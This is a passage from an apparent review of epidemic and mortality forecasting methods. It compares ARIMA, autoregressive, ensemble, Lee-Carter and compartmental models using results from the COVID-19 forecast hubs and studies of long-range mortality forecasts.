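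Each forecast used data from the previous one, three or seven days, or from all earlier days. ARIMA can't run on a single day of data, so only 27 comparisons included it. Lynch and Gore scored the methods by median absolute error in cases, so a large case total did not make the errors look small.

| Method | Comparisons won, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Moving average | 22 |
| Autoregression | 3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1 |
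| ARIMA | 1 |
| ARMA | 0 |

ARIMA did best only when forecasting for the whole state, seven days ahead from seven days of data. Its median error there was 312 cases, and it was not significantly better than the other models. In the counties and health districts, ARIMA always had a larger error than ARMA, which always had a larger error than the moving average. ARIMA's median error for the counties was also the least consistent.

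The moving average's success is hard to believe. Lynch and Gore describe it as giving equal weight to the previous days' totals. Because the total keeps rising, this average is below the latest total, which is itself below the future one, so it should do worse than persistence. Yet its median error in three-day-ahead forecasts for the counties was 0.76 cases, against 1.30 for persistence. Either the code did something different from the description, or the average included later totals.

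ARIMA's low rank doesn't depend on that result, but the study's design put it at a disadvantage. The main comparison used an ARIMA(1,1,1), and three days of totals leave only two daily changes to estimate its coefficients from. Lynch and Gore (2021), in *Application of one-, three-, and seven-day forecasts during early onset*, describe trying p and q from 1 to 3 and d from 1 to 2, which only adds coefficients. Simple rules need far less data. Persistence had a median error of 0.67 cases in one-day-ahead county forecasts, the same as the best moving average.

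Lynch and Gore advised against using ARIMA or ARMA early in an outbreak in places like Virginia, where only a few weeks of data existed and people were already taking precautions. They limited this advice to forecasts up to a week ahead and warned that their results might not apply to other places, periods or diseases.

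## COVID-19 forecasts submitted in advance

In April 2020, while many research groups were fitting ARIMA models to their own countries' counts, CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It worked much like FluSight, accepting weekly forecasts from any team. Its archive allows autoregressive models to be compared with other models on the same weeks, which is not possible with most ARIMA papers from 2020.

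### What the hubs collected

Teams submitting to the United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub began with weekly deaths and added cases in July 2020. They also forecast hospital admissions. A death forecast gave 23 quantiles for each state and each of the next four weeks. A case forecast needed only seven quantiles, but teams could also submit one for each of 3,143 counties. By May 2022 the hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

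Each week the organizers combined the submissions into an ensemble, which CDC published. At first the ensemble was the average of the teams' forecasts at each quantile, and from late July 2020 it was the median.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control funded a similar hub, which opened in March 2021 and covered cases and deaths in 32 countries. Both hubs used a persistence baseline.

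### Deaths in the United States

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of death forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared the ensemble and the baseline with 26 models that had submitted forecasts in at least 60% of those weeks. Across forecasts one to four weeks ahead, 17 of the 26 beat the baseline.

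| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.78 | 77% |
| Persistence baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| CEID-Walk | 1.00 | 78% |

CMU-TimeSeries, which has the same name as Carnegie Mellon's autoregressive flu entry, ranked tenth of the 26. CEID-Walk is a random walk, or ARIMA(0,1,0), with a simple rule for outliers, and it only matched the baseline. One likely reason for the gap is that CMU-TimeSeries used case counts and CEID-Walk did not, though the two models differ in other ways too. Most people who die of COVID-19 test positive some weeks earlier, so a rise in cases helps predict a rise in deaths. Some teams changed their methods during the 79 weeks, so a single score may cover several versions of a model.

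More models beat the persistence baseline at longer horizons. At one week ahead, 11 models had a lower average weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline's 35.8. At four weeks, the baseline's WIS had nearly doubled to 70.1, and 19 models beat it. The early warning that case counts give of deaths would explain this. Some of the baseline's largest errors came after a state reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, because persistence repeats that week's number in every forecast.

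The models did much worse when the trend turned. They generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In early December 2020, during the winter surge, the ensemble's four-week forecasts had their worst average weighted interval score (WIS) of the period, 111.7, and 15 of the 26 other models that submitted forecasts that week did better. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. It was rarely the best model for any single forecast, but it was in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

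### Cases in the United States

Cases were much harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the persistence baseline for the states, and 11 did for the country as a whole. Both counts include the hub's ensemble. These results do not support the abstract's statement that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline.

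The prediction intervals were far too narrow. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any geographic level. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and during the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, at the start of the Omicron wave, most locations' case counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

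Lopez and colleagues also divided each state's epidemic into phases, using estimates of how many people each case infected. Teams most often forecast an increase when cases were already at their peak. In the rising and falling phases, even a baseline that always forecasts no change did better than most teams, because its intervals were wider. Forecasts were less accurate relative to the baseline in small counties than in large ones, where chance matters less.

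The most accurate entry overall, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine learning models using weights its team chose by hand each week. It stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it avoided some of the weeks that were hardest to forecast. The teams described their methods too briefly for Lopez and colleagues to determine which techniques helped, so their study doesn't show whether autoregressive models did better or worse than others.

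Case counts give early warning of deaths, but forecasters have no comparable early signal for cases. New cases are among the first signs of a change in transmission, so an autoregression of cases cannot reflect the change until it appears in the case counts. Lopez and colleagues note that internet searches, medical claims and surveys have improved case forecasts only modestly.

### Europe

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers the European hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. Sherratt and colleagues scored 29 models and the ensemble separately for each combination of country, horizon and outcome. The median WIS relative to persistence was 0.71 for the ensemble and 1.04 for the other models, so more than half of the individual models' scores were worse than persistence.

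| Ensemble's median relative WIS | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The ensemble's advantage in forecasting cases almost disappeared at four weeks ahead. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a four-week forecast spans several rounds of transmission, and the effect of a small change in behavior or in the virus has time to multiply. Models were least accurate around turning points and differed widely in how well they accounted for new variants.

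These scores may overstate accuracy because Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made in the week of an anomalous count or the week after. They treated a count as anomalous if a later release changed it by more than 5%. The study compares the ensemble with the other models as a group and does not relate accuracy to method, so it does not show how autoregressive models ranked.

The study shows that the method of combining forecasts affects accuracy. The researchers rebuilt the ensemble in several ways and compared each version's interval scores with the baseline's. For deaths one week ahead, the ratio to the baseline's score (lower is better) was 1.81 with a plain average and 0.61 with a median. One extreme forecast can change an average a lot but barely changes a median. Giving more weight to models with better past scores made little difference to the median ensemble.

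*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluates forecasts from 15 models between January and April 2021. It reports that many of the models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but that the March rebound in cases caused by the Alpha variant was difficult to predict.

### Extending the latest change in deaths

Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, compared the official ensembles with a simple rule that, unlike persistence, follows the trend. The rule starts with the latest weekly number of deaths and adds the latest weekly change, smoothed to reduce noise, once for each week ahead. Without the smoothing, this would be an ARIMA(0,2,0) model.

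The table gives the total absolute error of the one-week forecasts, in deaths.

| | Latest change added | Persistence | Official ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2020 to June 2021 | 49,925 | 52,660 | 52,885 |
| United States, updated to January 2022 | 93,645 | 94,108 | 84,870 |
| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022 | 28,769 | 30,353 | 30,942 |

In the first American comparison, even persistence was as good as an ensemble of dozens of models. With the later data, the ensemble was about 10% better than persistence. The European result is unclear because the paper's discussion says the ensemble had the lower total error, but the figures in its results contradict this. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble was clearly better than persistence, with an error about 35% smaller in the first American comparison.

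This does not contradict Cramer and colleagues' much better result for the ensemble. Their score covers individual states, horizons up to four weeks and the width of the intervals, while Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher scored only the central forecast of one large total, in which many local errors cancel. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher's rule also had an advantage, since they appear to have used death counts downloaded afterwards. They used far heavier smoothing in the second American comparison than in the first, which makes the rule more like persistence and explains why the two are almost equally accurate there.

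### Testing ARIMA on hospital admissions and wastewater

Hospital admissions are less affected than case counts by how many people get tested. Shandross, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting COVID-19 with Temporal Hierarchies and Ensemble Methods*, used ARIMA models to forecast daily admissions up to 28 days ahead. Daily counts are noisy, partly because hospitals record fewer admissions at weekends and add some weekend admissions to Monday's count. Weekly totals remove that pattern but are slower to show changes in the trend.

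Their method uses both:

1. Add up the daily counts into longer periods, such as 7 and 14 days.
2. Fit a model to each of these series and forecast each one separately.
3. Adjust the forecasts so that the days add up to the weeks and the weeks to the fortnights.

For example, the daily model might forecast 700 admissions over the next seven days and the weekly model 770. The adjustment produces a total between the two, depending on how much weight each forecast gets, and changes the daily forecasts so that they add up to it.

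Shandross and colleagues made each forecast from the data available on its date. They used the period up to October 2021 to choose the best of 27 candidate models, including ordinary and seasonal ARIMA models, and tested the chosen ones on the following 48 weeks, which included the Omicron wave. The best grouped model ranked second or third of 14, depending on the measure or comparison. It beat the baseline and three of the four individual hub models, and did slightly better than the hub's ensemble when admissions were changing quickly.

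This is much stronger evidence than the ARIMA papers of 2020 because it uses saved data and a separate test period. It is still retrospective, though, and only four submitted models met the researchers' completeness requirements, so second or third place does not mean the method would have outranked nearly every team in the hub.

Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, tested ARIMA on a different measure, the amount of virus in sewage. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they see a doctor. The study compared 11 models on 133 weekly forecasts from March 2022 to September 2024, for the United States and four regions. Each model was refitted every week to the latest ten weeks of data.

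For forecasts one and two weeks ahead, ARIMA and a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve through the data, were the most accurate in most regions. At three and four weeks, the best forecasts came from ensembles of models that add together several overlapping waves, each of which grows and then levels off. Prophet and a straight line did poorly throughout. An ARIMA model fitted to ten weeks of data has no seasonal history and little basis for forecasting a peak, which probably explains why it was no longer among the most accurate at longer horizons.

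The test used data released in October 2024 for every forecast date, so it does not measure how data revisions affect accuracy. Its results also do not apply directly to hospital admissions, because the target was an index of viral activity, which often rises 2 to 12 days before admissions do.

### The pooled autoregression of 2024–25

By the 2024–25 season, the US hub's main target was weekly hospital admissions. According to Delphi, the ensemble had the best average weighted interval score, 35.2 (lower is better). The best single model, UMass-ar6_pooled from the University of Massachusetts, scored 37.8, or 7% higher. CMU-TimeSeries scored 44.8.

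UMass-ar6_pooled is a very simple model. It predicts the fourth root of a state's admissions from the values in the previous six weeks:

z(i,t) = φ₁z(i,t−1) + φ₂z(i,t−2) + … + φ₆z(i,t−6) + e(i,t)

Here z(i,t) is the fourth root of admissions in state i in week t. "Pooled" means that the six φ coefficients are the same for every state. Only the size of the errors e differs between states, so a state with erratic counts gets wider intervals. A few years of admissions data from a single state provide little basis for estimating the coefficients, but the pooled model uses data from all the states together.

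Like a logarithm, the fourth root evens out the errors, and it also works when a state has no admissions. It allows larger percentage errors when counts are small, which suits hospital data because chance has a larger relative effect on small counts. An error of 0.1 on the transformed scale changes a forecast of 16 admissions to about 19.4 (more than 20%), but changes a forecast of 10,000 to about 10,400 (4%).

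The season also favored a model without yearly terms, because the wave started later than in earlier years and many states had hardly any winter peak. Delphi's forecasts based only on the usual level for the time of year scored about 4.6 times as badly as those of its best model, compared with about twice as badly for influenza. CMU-TimeSeries relied partly on such a forecast early in the season, as it did for influenza, and its poor forecasts in the first weeks account for much of its low rank.

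One of Delphi's autoregressions, which also used emergency department visits, beat the hub's ensemble when Delphi scored it afterwards. This is weaker evidence than the live result for UMass-ar6_pooled, because Delphi had several candidates to choose from by then.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Google researchers Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) reported a system that had outperformed the hub's ensemble for the same season. A large language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it and calculates its WIS on past data. A search algorithm then picks one of the programs written so far for the language model to revise, favoring those with good scores but sometimes choosing ones the model has seldom revised. Each run produced 2,000 programs.

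For each forecast period in 2024–25, the system chose the program that had done best over the previous six weeks and used it to forecast the current week and the next three. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the ensemble. These figures can't be compared with Delphi's 35.2 and 37.8, which come from a different set of forecasts. The same ensemble scored 35.2 in that set.

Google made none of its 2024–25 forecasts in real time. Its researchers ran the whole test on data as of May 1, 2025, after most corrections had arrived, while the hub's teams had worked with the first published figures. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) used Google's files to check how much this difference mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count available to the teams was later revised.

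| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where revisions barely changed the count, Google's system and the ensemble were equally accurate. One forecast date, December 28, 2024, when holiday reporting was unreliable, accounted for 28% of Google's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the gain came from the revised data. That may be slightly too strong, since Google's system was also 8% better where the count changed by only 1% to 5%. Delphi found that giving one of its COVID-19 autoregressions the final data hardly changed the model's score, so the benefit of revised data depends on the model. Still, the table gives little evidence that Google's system would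 have beaten the ensemble with the data available at the time.

Aygün and colleagues also reported 14 programs that beat the ensemble, ten of them hybrids of two existing methods. The methods that appeared most often in these hybrids were UMass-ar6_pooled and a forecast based on the usual level for the time of year. The test covered only three forecast dates in April 2025, when admissions had passed their peak in most states, and it used the same revised data.

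A revised version of the system, which combines several programs into an ensemble instead of choosing one, submitted live forecasts to the hubs during the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk report that it ranked first on the leaderboard for all three diseases it covered.

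## Yearly deaths and long-range disease burden

Pension funds and health ministries plan for deaths decades ahead, much further than any model can forecast an epidemic. Yearly death rates are easier to extrapolate than weekly case counts because they have fallen fairly steadily in rich countries for most of the past century. Some long-range forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

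### The Lee-Carter model

In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published what became the standard method of forecasting death rates. A separate ARIMA model for each age group would take about twenty equations, and nothing would keep their forecasts consistent with each other. Lee and Carter instead wrote the death rate m at age x in year t as

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + e(x,t)

Here a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over all the years, and k(t) is a single index of mortality in year t. The coefficient b(x) measures how strongly the rate at age x responds to changes in the index, and e(x,t) is the remainder. Doubling every k and halving every b would give the same death rates, so Lee and Carter required the b values to add up to 1 and the k values to add up to 0.

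To estimate the model, they subtracted a(x) from the log rates, leaving a table with a row for each age and a column for each year. They then used singular value decomposition to find the set of age values and the set of yearly values whose products come closest to that table. This fit gives a log rate at age 10 as much weight as one at age 80, when far more people die, so they adjusted each year's k until the model reproduced that year's total deaths.

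Only k changes over time, so it is the only thing to forecast. In the American data, apart from the 1918 influenza pandemic, it behaved like a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + u(t)

This is ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, which is the persistence baseline plus the same step every year. Lee and Carter estimated the drift d at −0.365 and the standard deviation of the yearly error u at 0.652.

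Rodríguez's course notes, *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), start from an index of −11.05 in 1989. The forecast lowers the index by 0.365 a year, so it reaches −33.3 in 2050, 61 years later. The yearly errors have a standard deviation of 0.652 and accumulate, so the standard deviation of the 2050 forecast is 0.652 × √61 = 5.09. The table shows one age group with a b of 0.05, a value chosen for illustration.

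| Year | Index k | 95% interval | Death rate as a share of 1989 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −11.4 | −12.7 to −10.1 | 98% | 92% to 105% |
| 2013 | −19.8 | −26.1 to −13.5 | 65% | 47% to 88% |
| 2050 | −33.3 | −43.3 to −23.3 | 33% | 20% to 54% |

With every age group included, Rodríguez forecasts a life expectancy of 84.3 years in 2050 (95% interval 80.7 to 87.7). The Social Security Administration, which runs the US public pension system, predicted 80.2.

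These intervals treat the drift as exactly known. Lee and Carter acknowledged that allowing for error in it would raise the standard error by 25% after 50 years. They estimated the drift from 89 yearly changes, so its standard error is 0.652/√89 = 0.069. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after 50 years it contributes 3.5 to the standard error of the forecast, compared with 4.6 from the yearly shocks. Together they give a standard error of 5.8, which is 25% more than 4.6. After ten years the difference is only about 5%.

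Drift also distorts the age pattern. In the Lee-Carter model, the log death rate at each age changes by b(x)·d every year, indefinitely. If the rate falls by 3% a year at one age and 1% at another, the ratio of the two rates changes by a factor of about 2.7 in 50 years. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, showed that the model is a special case of a simpler one, a random walk with drift for all ages, and proved that both eventually forecast unrealistic age profiles.

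### How the forecasts turned out

*The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a Social Security Administration working paper, reports a rolling-origin test on 16 rich countries. The first forecasts used data up to 1979, the last used data up to the early 2000s, and the longest extended 23 to 25 years ahead. The competing model was a first-order autoregression of each age group's yearly rate of improvement, with errors allowed to correlate across ages.

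Lee-Carter and the autoregression were about equally accurate. Lee-Carter had the smaller error for life expectancy in seven countries and the autoregression in nine. Both tended to underestimate life expectancy. Outside Japan and the United States, between 70% and 99% of the forecasts were too low. In most of the countries, all forecasts 16 or more years ahead were too low.

The main reason is probably that the age pattern of improvement is fixed. In the first half of the twentieth century, death rates fell fastest among infants and children. Later they fell faster among old people, but a model fitted to the whole century still predicts much of the future improvement among the young, who have few deaths left to prevent. The forecasts were most often too pessimistic for people over 65, whose death rates have the largest effect on the result.

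*Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) found the same bias over a longer period. The test used 9,507 forecasts of life expectancy, up to 50 years ahead, based on the Human Mortality Database, a collection of national death records. Lee-Carter's mean absolute error was 3.8 years, and its forecasts were on average 3.2 years too low. Overestimates therefore accounted for only about 8% of the total error.

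Lee-Carter still had the lowest overall error of the four methods Clark compared. Clark's own method, which uses data from many countries to estimate how fast mortality falls at each level, had an error of 4.1 years but an average bias of only 1.1 years, in the opposite direction. The third method, Clark's version of the one behind the United Nations' population projections, forecasts life expectancy from a curve relating a country's gains to its current level, then uses a form of Lee-Carter to estimate death rates by age. It was the most accurate up to about 12 years ahead, but its forecasts averaged 3.3 years too high over the whole test.

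Forecast errors for men and women can cancel out when the sexes are combined. Seligman, Greenberg and Tuljapurkar checked Lee-Carter forecasts of life expectancy in developed countries since 1990 in *Convergence in male and female life expectancy*. The forecasts for both sexes combined were accurate, but those for men were much too low and those for women somewhat too high. The forecasts for men were wrong even though the model's assumptions held. The men's mortality index had kept falling at a constant rate, and a single index still explained most of the variation.

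Forecasts have generally been too pessimistic, but the United States is an exception. Life expectancy there was about 75 years in 1989, so a forecast of 84.3 for 2050 implies a gain of about 0.15 years a year. *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026) reports that the actual gain averaged 0.12 years from 2000 to 2019 and only 0.03 from 2010 to 2019. A constant drift estimated from most of a century of data adjusts very slowly to such a slowdown.

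### Intervals that are too narrow and too wide

In *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, Shang, Booth and Hyndman (2011) tested ten related methods on data for men and women in 14 countries, forecasting one year ahead over a 30-year test period. The Lee-Carter method's 80% intervals for death rates contained only 24% of the outcomes for men and 16% for women. Its intervals for life expectancy contained about half.

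In the Social Security test, Lee-Carter's 90% intervals for death rates were also too narrow in most of the 16 countries, and in 14 of them they contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes for people over 65. The intervals for life expectancy were too wide. In Japan, the death rate intervals contained 36% of the outcomes, while the life expectancy intervals contained all 276.

Both results can follow from the model's use of a single index. The model doesn't simulate separate future errors for each age, so it leaves out much of what moves the rate at an age such as 82. When it simulates life expectancy, all the ages move together and their errors add up, whereas real errors at different ages partly cancel. The Social Security test also kept wars and the 1918 pandemic in the data, which raises the estimated size of the yearly shocks.

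Shang and colleagues' test also differed in the rates from which the forecast starts. The original method starts from the model's fitted rates for the last year of data, which can differ from the actual rates. Lee and Timothy Miller found in 2001 that this mismatch amounted to 0.6 years of life expectancy. The Social Security test avoided it by starting from the actual rates. In Rodríguez's notes, this change made forecasts from 1989 for 2013 much better, especially between the ages of 20 and 50.

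Starting from actual rates corrects the center of the forecast but does little to fix the width of its intervals. In Shang and colleagues' test, the Lee-Miller variant's 80% intervals for death rates contained 22% of the outcomes for men and 26% for women. A more elaborate method uses up to six age patterns and gives recent years more weight. The coverage of its 80% intervals was off by about 18 percentage points on average, compared with 56 to 64 for Lee-Carter.

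### What a pandemic does to a random walk

A random walk forecast starts from the last observed value and does not return to the earlier trend, so a pandemic in the last year of data raises the forecast for every later year.

In the earlier example, if the death rate rose by 15% in one year in the age group with a b of 0.05, the log rate would rise by 0.14, which corresponds to 2.8 units of the index. That is more than four times the standard deviation of 0.652 and would cancel almost eight years of progress. If the data ended in that year, all forecasts would start 2.8 units too high. The drift estimate would also weaken, from −0.365 to about −0.334 with 89 yearly changes, because it depends only on the first and last values of the index.

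Death rates did not return to their old path all at once after the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster can leave the pandemic years out, as Lee and Carter did with 1918, but *The long shadow of pandemic* models a jump in 2020 whose effect on each cause of death fades over the following years. It projects that life expectancy will rise by 0.10 years annually from 2023 to 2030 and by about 0.06 years annually after that.

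The model also allows for new jumps. The lower end of its interval drops in 2026, by which point more than 5% of the simulated futures contain another jump. If the first possible jump is in 2024, this implies a chance of roughly 2% a year. Lee and Carter had earlier included a small yearly chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 and reported that it hardly changed their projections. A chance of that size has little effect on the central forecast, but it is relevant to health services that have to plan for bad years.

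### The Global Burden of Disease forecasts

The Lee-Carter method models deaths from all causes together and uses no information about why people die. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, estimates deaths and illness by cause for nearly every country. ARIMA is only one part of its forecasting method.

Foreman, Marquez and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting life expectancy, years of life lost, and all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, forecast 250 causes of death in 195 countries and territories up to 2040. For most causes, the forecast has three parts:

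ln(death rate) = risk factors + underlying trend + r(t)

The first part depends on forecast levels of risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure, and of some interventions such as vaccines. The underlying trend depends on income, education, fertility among women under 25, and time. The last part, r(t), is what the other two leave unexplained, and an ARIMA model extends it into the future.

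Suppose that risk factors and development account for a 2% yearly fall in deaths from some disease, but the actual fall has been 3%. The remaining 1% yearly decline is unexplained. A random walk with drift would continue this decline throughout the forecast, so after 28 years the death rate would be 24% lower than risk factors and development alone imply. Nobody knows what caused the extra decline, so it is risky to assume that it will last for decades.

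The version that forecasts to 2050, *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, published in 2024, weakens this drift over time. If the drift shrank at an illustrative rate of a tenth each year, the same unexplained decline would lower the death rate by only about 9%. This version also applies the ARIMA part to deaths from all causes combined, then adjusts the forecasts for single causes to fit that total.

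Foreman and colleagues tested their approach out of sample by fitting it to estimates for 1990 to 2006 and forecasting 2007 to 2016. The test is limited evidence for the published forecasts because ten years is less than half the distance to 2040, and a single starting date covers only one period, which had no pandemic as severe as COVID-19.

The other weakness is that many countries do not register most deaths, so their "observed" death rates for 2016 are themselves estimates from a model that uses income, education and similar variables. The forecasting model uses the same kind of variables, so agreement between the two partly shows that one model can reproduce another. The test is most convincing for countries with complete death records.

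### Fitting ARIMA to published estimates

In many papers, researchers take a shorter route by downloading the GBD's yearly estimates for one disease, usually starting in 1990, fitting an automatically chosen ARIMA model and projecting the number of cases to 2030 or 2050. The software treats each estimate as a count, although it comes from a model and has an uncertainty interval. If the GBD estimate for 2021 is 200,000 cases, with an interval of 150,000 to 260,000, the ARIMA forecast starts from exactly 200,000.

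Interpolation in the GBD estimates makes an ARIMA model's fit look better than it should. For many non-fatal conditions, the GBD's disease model has estimated only about every fifth year and interpolated the years between. Suppose it estimates 100,000 cases in 2010 and 110,000 in 2015. Interpolating on the log scale gives growth of 1.9% a year. An ARIMA model that differences the logged series twice forecasts 2012 to 2015 without error, because those values follow from the values for 2010 and 2011.

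A held-out test can succeed for the same reason. If the researchers hold out 2017 to 2019, and the estimates for 2015 to 2019 lie on one such line, the training data contain the slope of the test years. A MAPE below 1% would then give almost no information about how the disease will develop after 2019.

The series is also too short to test these papers' forecasts to 2050. Yearly estimates from 1990 to 2021 provide 32 values, and 2050 is 29 years past the last one, so holding out 29 years would leave only three for fitting. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* used the sensible rule that the fitting period should be at least as long as the forecast. By that rule, 32 values allow a test of at most 16 years ahead.

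Waiting for a later release does not fully solve the problem, because each new round of the GBD re-estimates the whole series back to 1990. The hypothetical figures below show how these revisions can confuse a comparison.

| Cases (millions) | 2019 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release, with ARIMA projection | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10% |
| New release | 1.15 | 1.25 | 9% |

The projection for 2023 is 12% below the figure in the new release because that release raised the 2019 figure by 15%. The projected growth was slightly too high. A fair check compares growth within each release, or refits the ARIMA model to the revised history. Even then, if a country has had no new survey since 2019, its 2023 figure comes mostly from the GBD's own assumptions.

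Public datasets make it easy to write many papers of this kind by changing only the disease or the country. In May 2025, Suchak and colleagues reported a related pattern in *PLOS Biology*, finding 341 formulaic papers that each used NHANES, a US national health survey, to link a single factor to a health condition. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 up to early October. They tested associations, so the count does not measure the accuracy of ARIMA projections, but free data creates the same incentive to repeat a template.

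### Expected deaths when nothing unusual happens

Some forecasts serve as baselines for comparison, such as the expected deaths that Serfling and his successors compared with the actual number. An interrupted time series applies the same idea to a policy, such as a new vaccine or a smoking ban. The simplest ARIMA version is an ARIMAX model with an outside variable that is 0 before the policy and 1 after it, and its coefficient estimates the policy's effect. The method assumes that without the policy the series would have continued as before. If something else that affects the series changed in the same month, the coefficient includes that effect too.

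A small error in the baseline has a large effect on the estimate of excess deaths. If a model expects 100,000 deaths in a year and 110,000 people die, the estimated excess is 10,000. If the true expected number was 98,000, the forecast was off by about 2%, but the true excess was 12,000, a fifth higher than the estimate.

The same applies to life expectancy. *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy in 27 countries* measures each country's loss in 2020 against a Lee-Carter projection rather than the 2019 value. This is reasonable where life expectancy was rising, since the country also lost the expected gain. But in Shang and colleagues' test, the original Lee-Carter method's one-year forecasts were on average 0.74 years too high for women and 0.26 for men. A benchmark with that error would overstate the women's loss by about nine months. The Lee-Miller variant was almost unbiased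 for women and 0.14 years too low for men.

No one can observe how many people would have died in 2020 without COVID-19, so researchers can test the method only on ordinary years. *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) tested three versions of Serfling's regression by forecasting death rates one year ahead for periods before the pandemic. One version used a fixed trend and a fixed seasonal pattern, one let both change smoothly over time, and one combined a smoothly changing trend with a fixed seasonal pattern.

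The combined version was the most accurate in 13 of 25 comparisons, the fully fixed version in seven and the fully flexible one in four. By root mean square error, the numbers were 13, nine and three. A flexible seasonal pattern probably follows the last few winters too closely, and a bad influenza winter then distorts the next year's forecast. The combined version was not the best in almost half of the comparisons, so a researcher can't safely assume that it suits a particular country.

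The researchers then used the method to forecast deaths from March 2020 to December 2022 as if there had been no pandemic. Deaths exceeded the forecast by visibly more than in earlier years, and the first wave came outside the usual season. Deaths also rise above the prediction interval in ordinary epidemic winters, mostly between December and March, so an excess in those months is not by itself evidence of anything new.

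The forecast covered 34 months, although the test had looked only one year ahead. Over the longer period, the result depends more on how the smooth trend continues past the last observation. The method has settings that either extend the trend as a straight line or hold it at its last level, which is the same choice as between a random walk with and without drift. If death rates had been falling by 1.5% a year, the two baselines would differ by about 4% at the end of 2022. In a country where 100,000 people die each year, that is about 4,000 expected deaths a year.

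## Time-series, regression and compartmental models compared

Serfling's regression forecasts deaths from the date, and an ARIMA model forecasts them from recent counts. Neither includes the number of people who can still catch a disease. Compartmental models do, so they should be better at forecasting a peak, but they have rarely had a clear advantage in forecasting contests. Part of the reason is that, over a few weeks, the equations for the spread of an infection are nearly the same as those of an autoregression.

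### What each approach assumes

A regression on season, trend and weather assumes that disease will keep following those variables as it did in the past, whatever the latest counts are. An autoregression assumes that recent counts hold most of the useful information and that the relation between one week's count and the next stays the same, so it applies the same coefficients whether an epidemic is starting, peaking or ending.

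A compartmental model starts from how infection spreads. In the simplest version, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, S people are susceptible and I are infectious, out of a population of N:

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate. People who recover are immune. At the start, each case infects β/γ others on average. This average is the reproduction number, R, which falls in proportion to the susceptible share of the population, S/N. If R starts at 1.2, cases stop growing once a sixth of the population is immune, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

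Most comparisons of forecasts divide the methods into two groups, statistical and mechanistic. *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* classes a method as statistical if it models an outbreak as a time series without representing transmission, so regression and autoregression fall in the same group. Mechanistic methods include compartmental models and agent-based models, which simulate individual people.

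Many models mix the approaches. A count regression with an autoregressive part can take the form

expected cases in week t = ν(t) + λ·y(t−1)

where ν(t) follows the season or the weather, and λ·y(t−1) carries over last week's cases. The time-series SIR model, which Bärbel Finkenstädt and Bryan Grenfell published for measles in 2000, adds the susceptible population:

ln I(t+1) = ln β(t) + α·ln I(t) + ln(S(t)/N)

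S(t+1) = S(t) + births − I(t+1)

The first line is an autoregression of log cases with a seasonal term and an extra term for S, the share of people still susceptible. Before vaccination, nearly every child caught measles, so researchers could reconstruct S from births and reported cases. That is much harder for influenza or COVID-19, which people can catch repeatedly.

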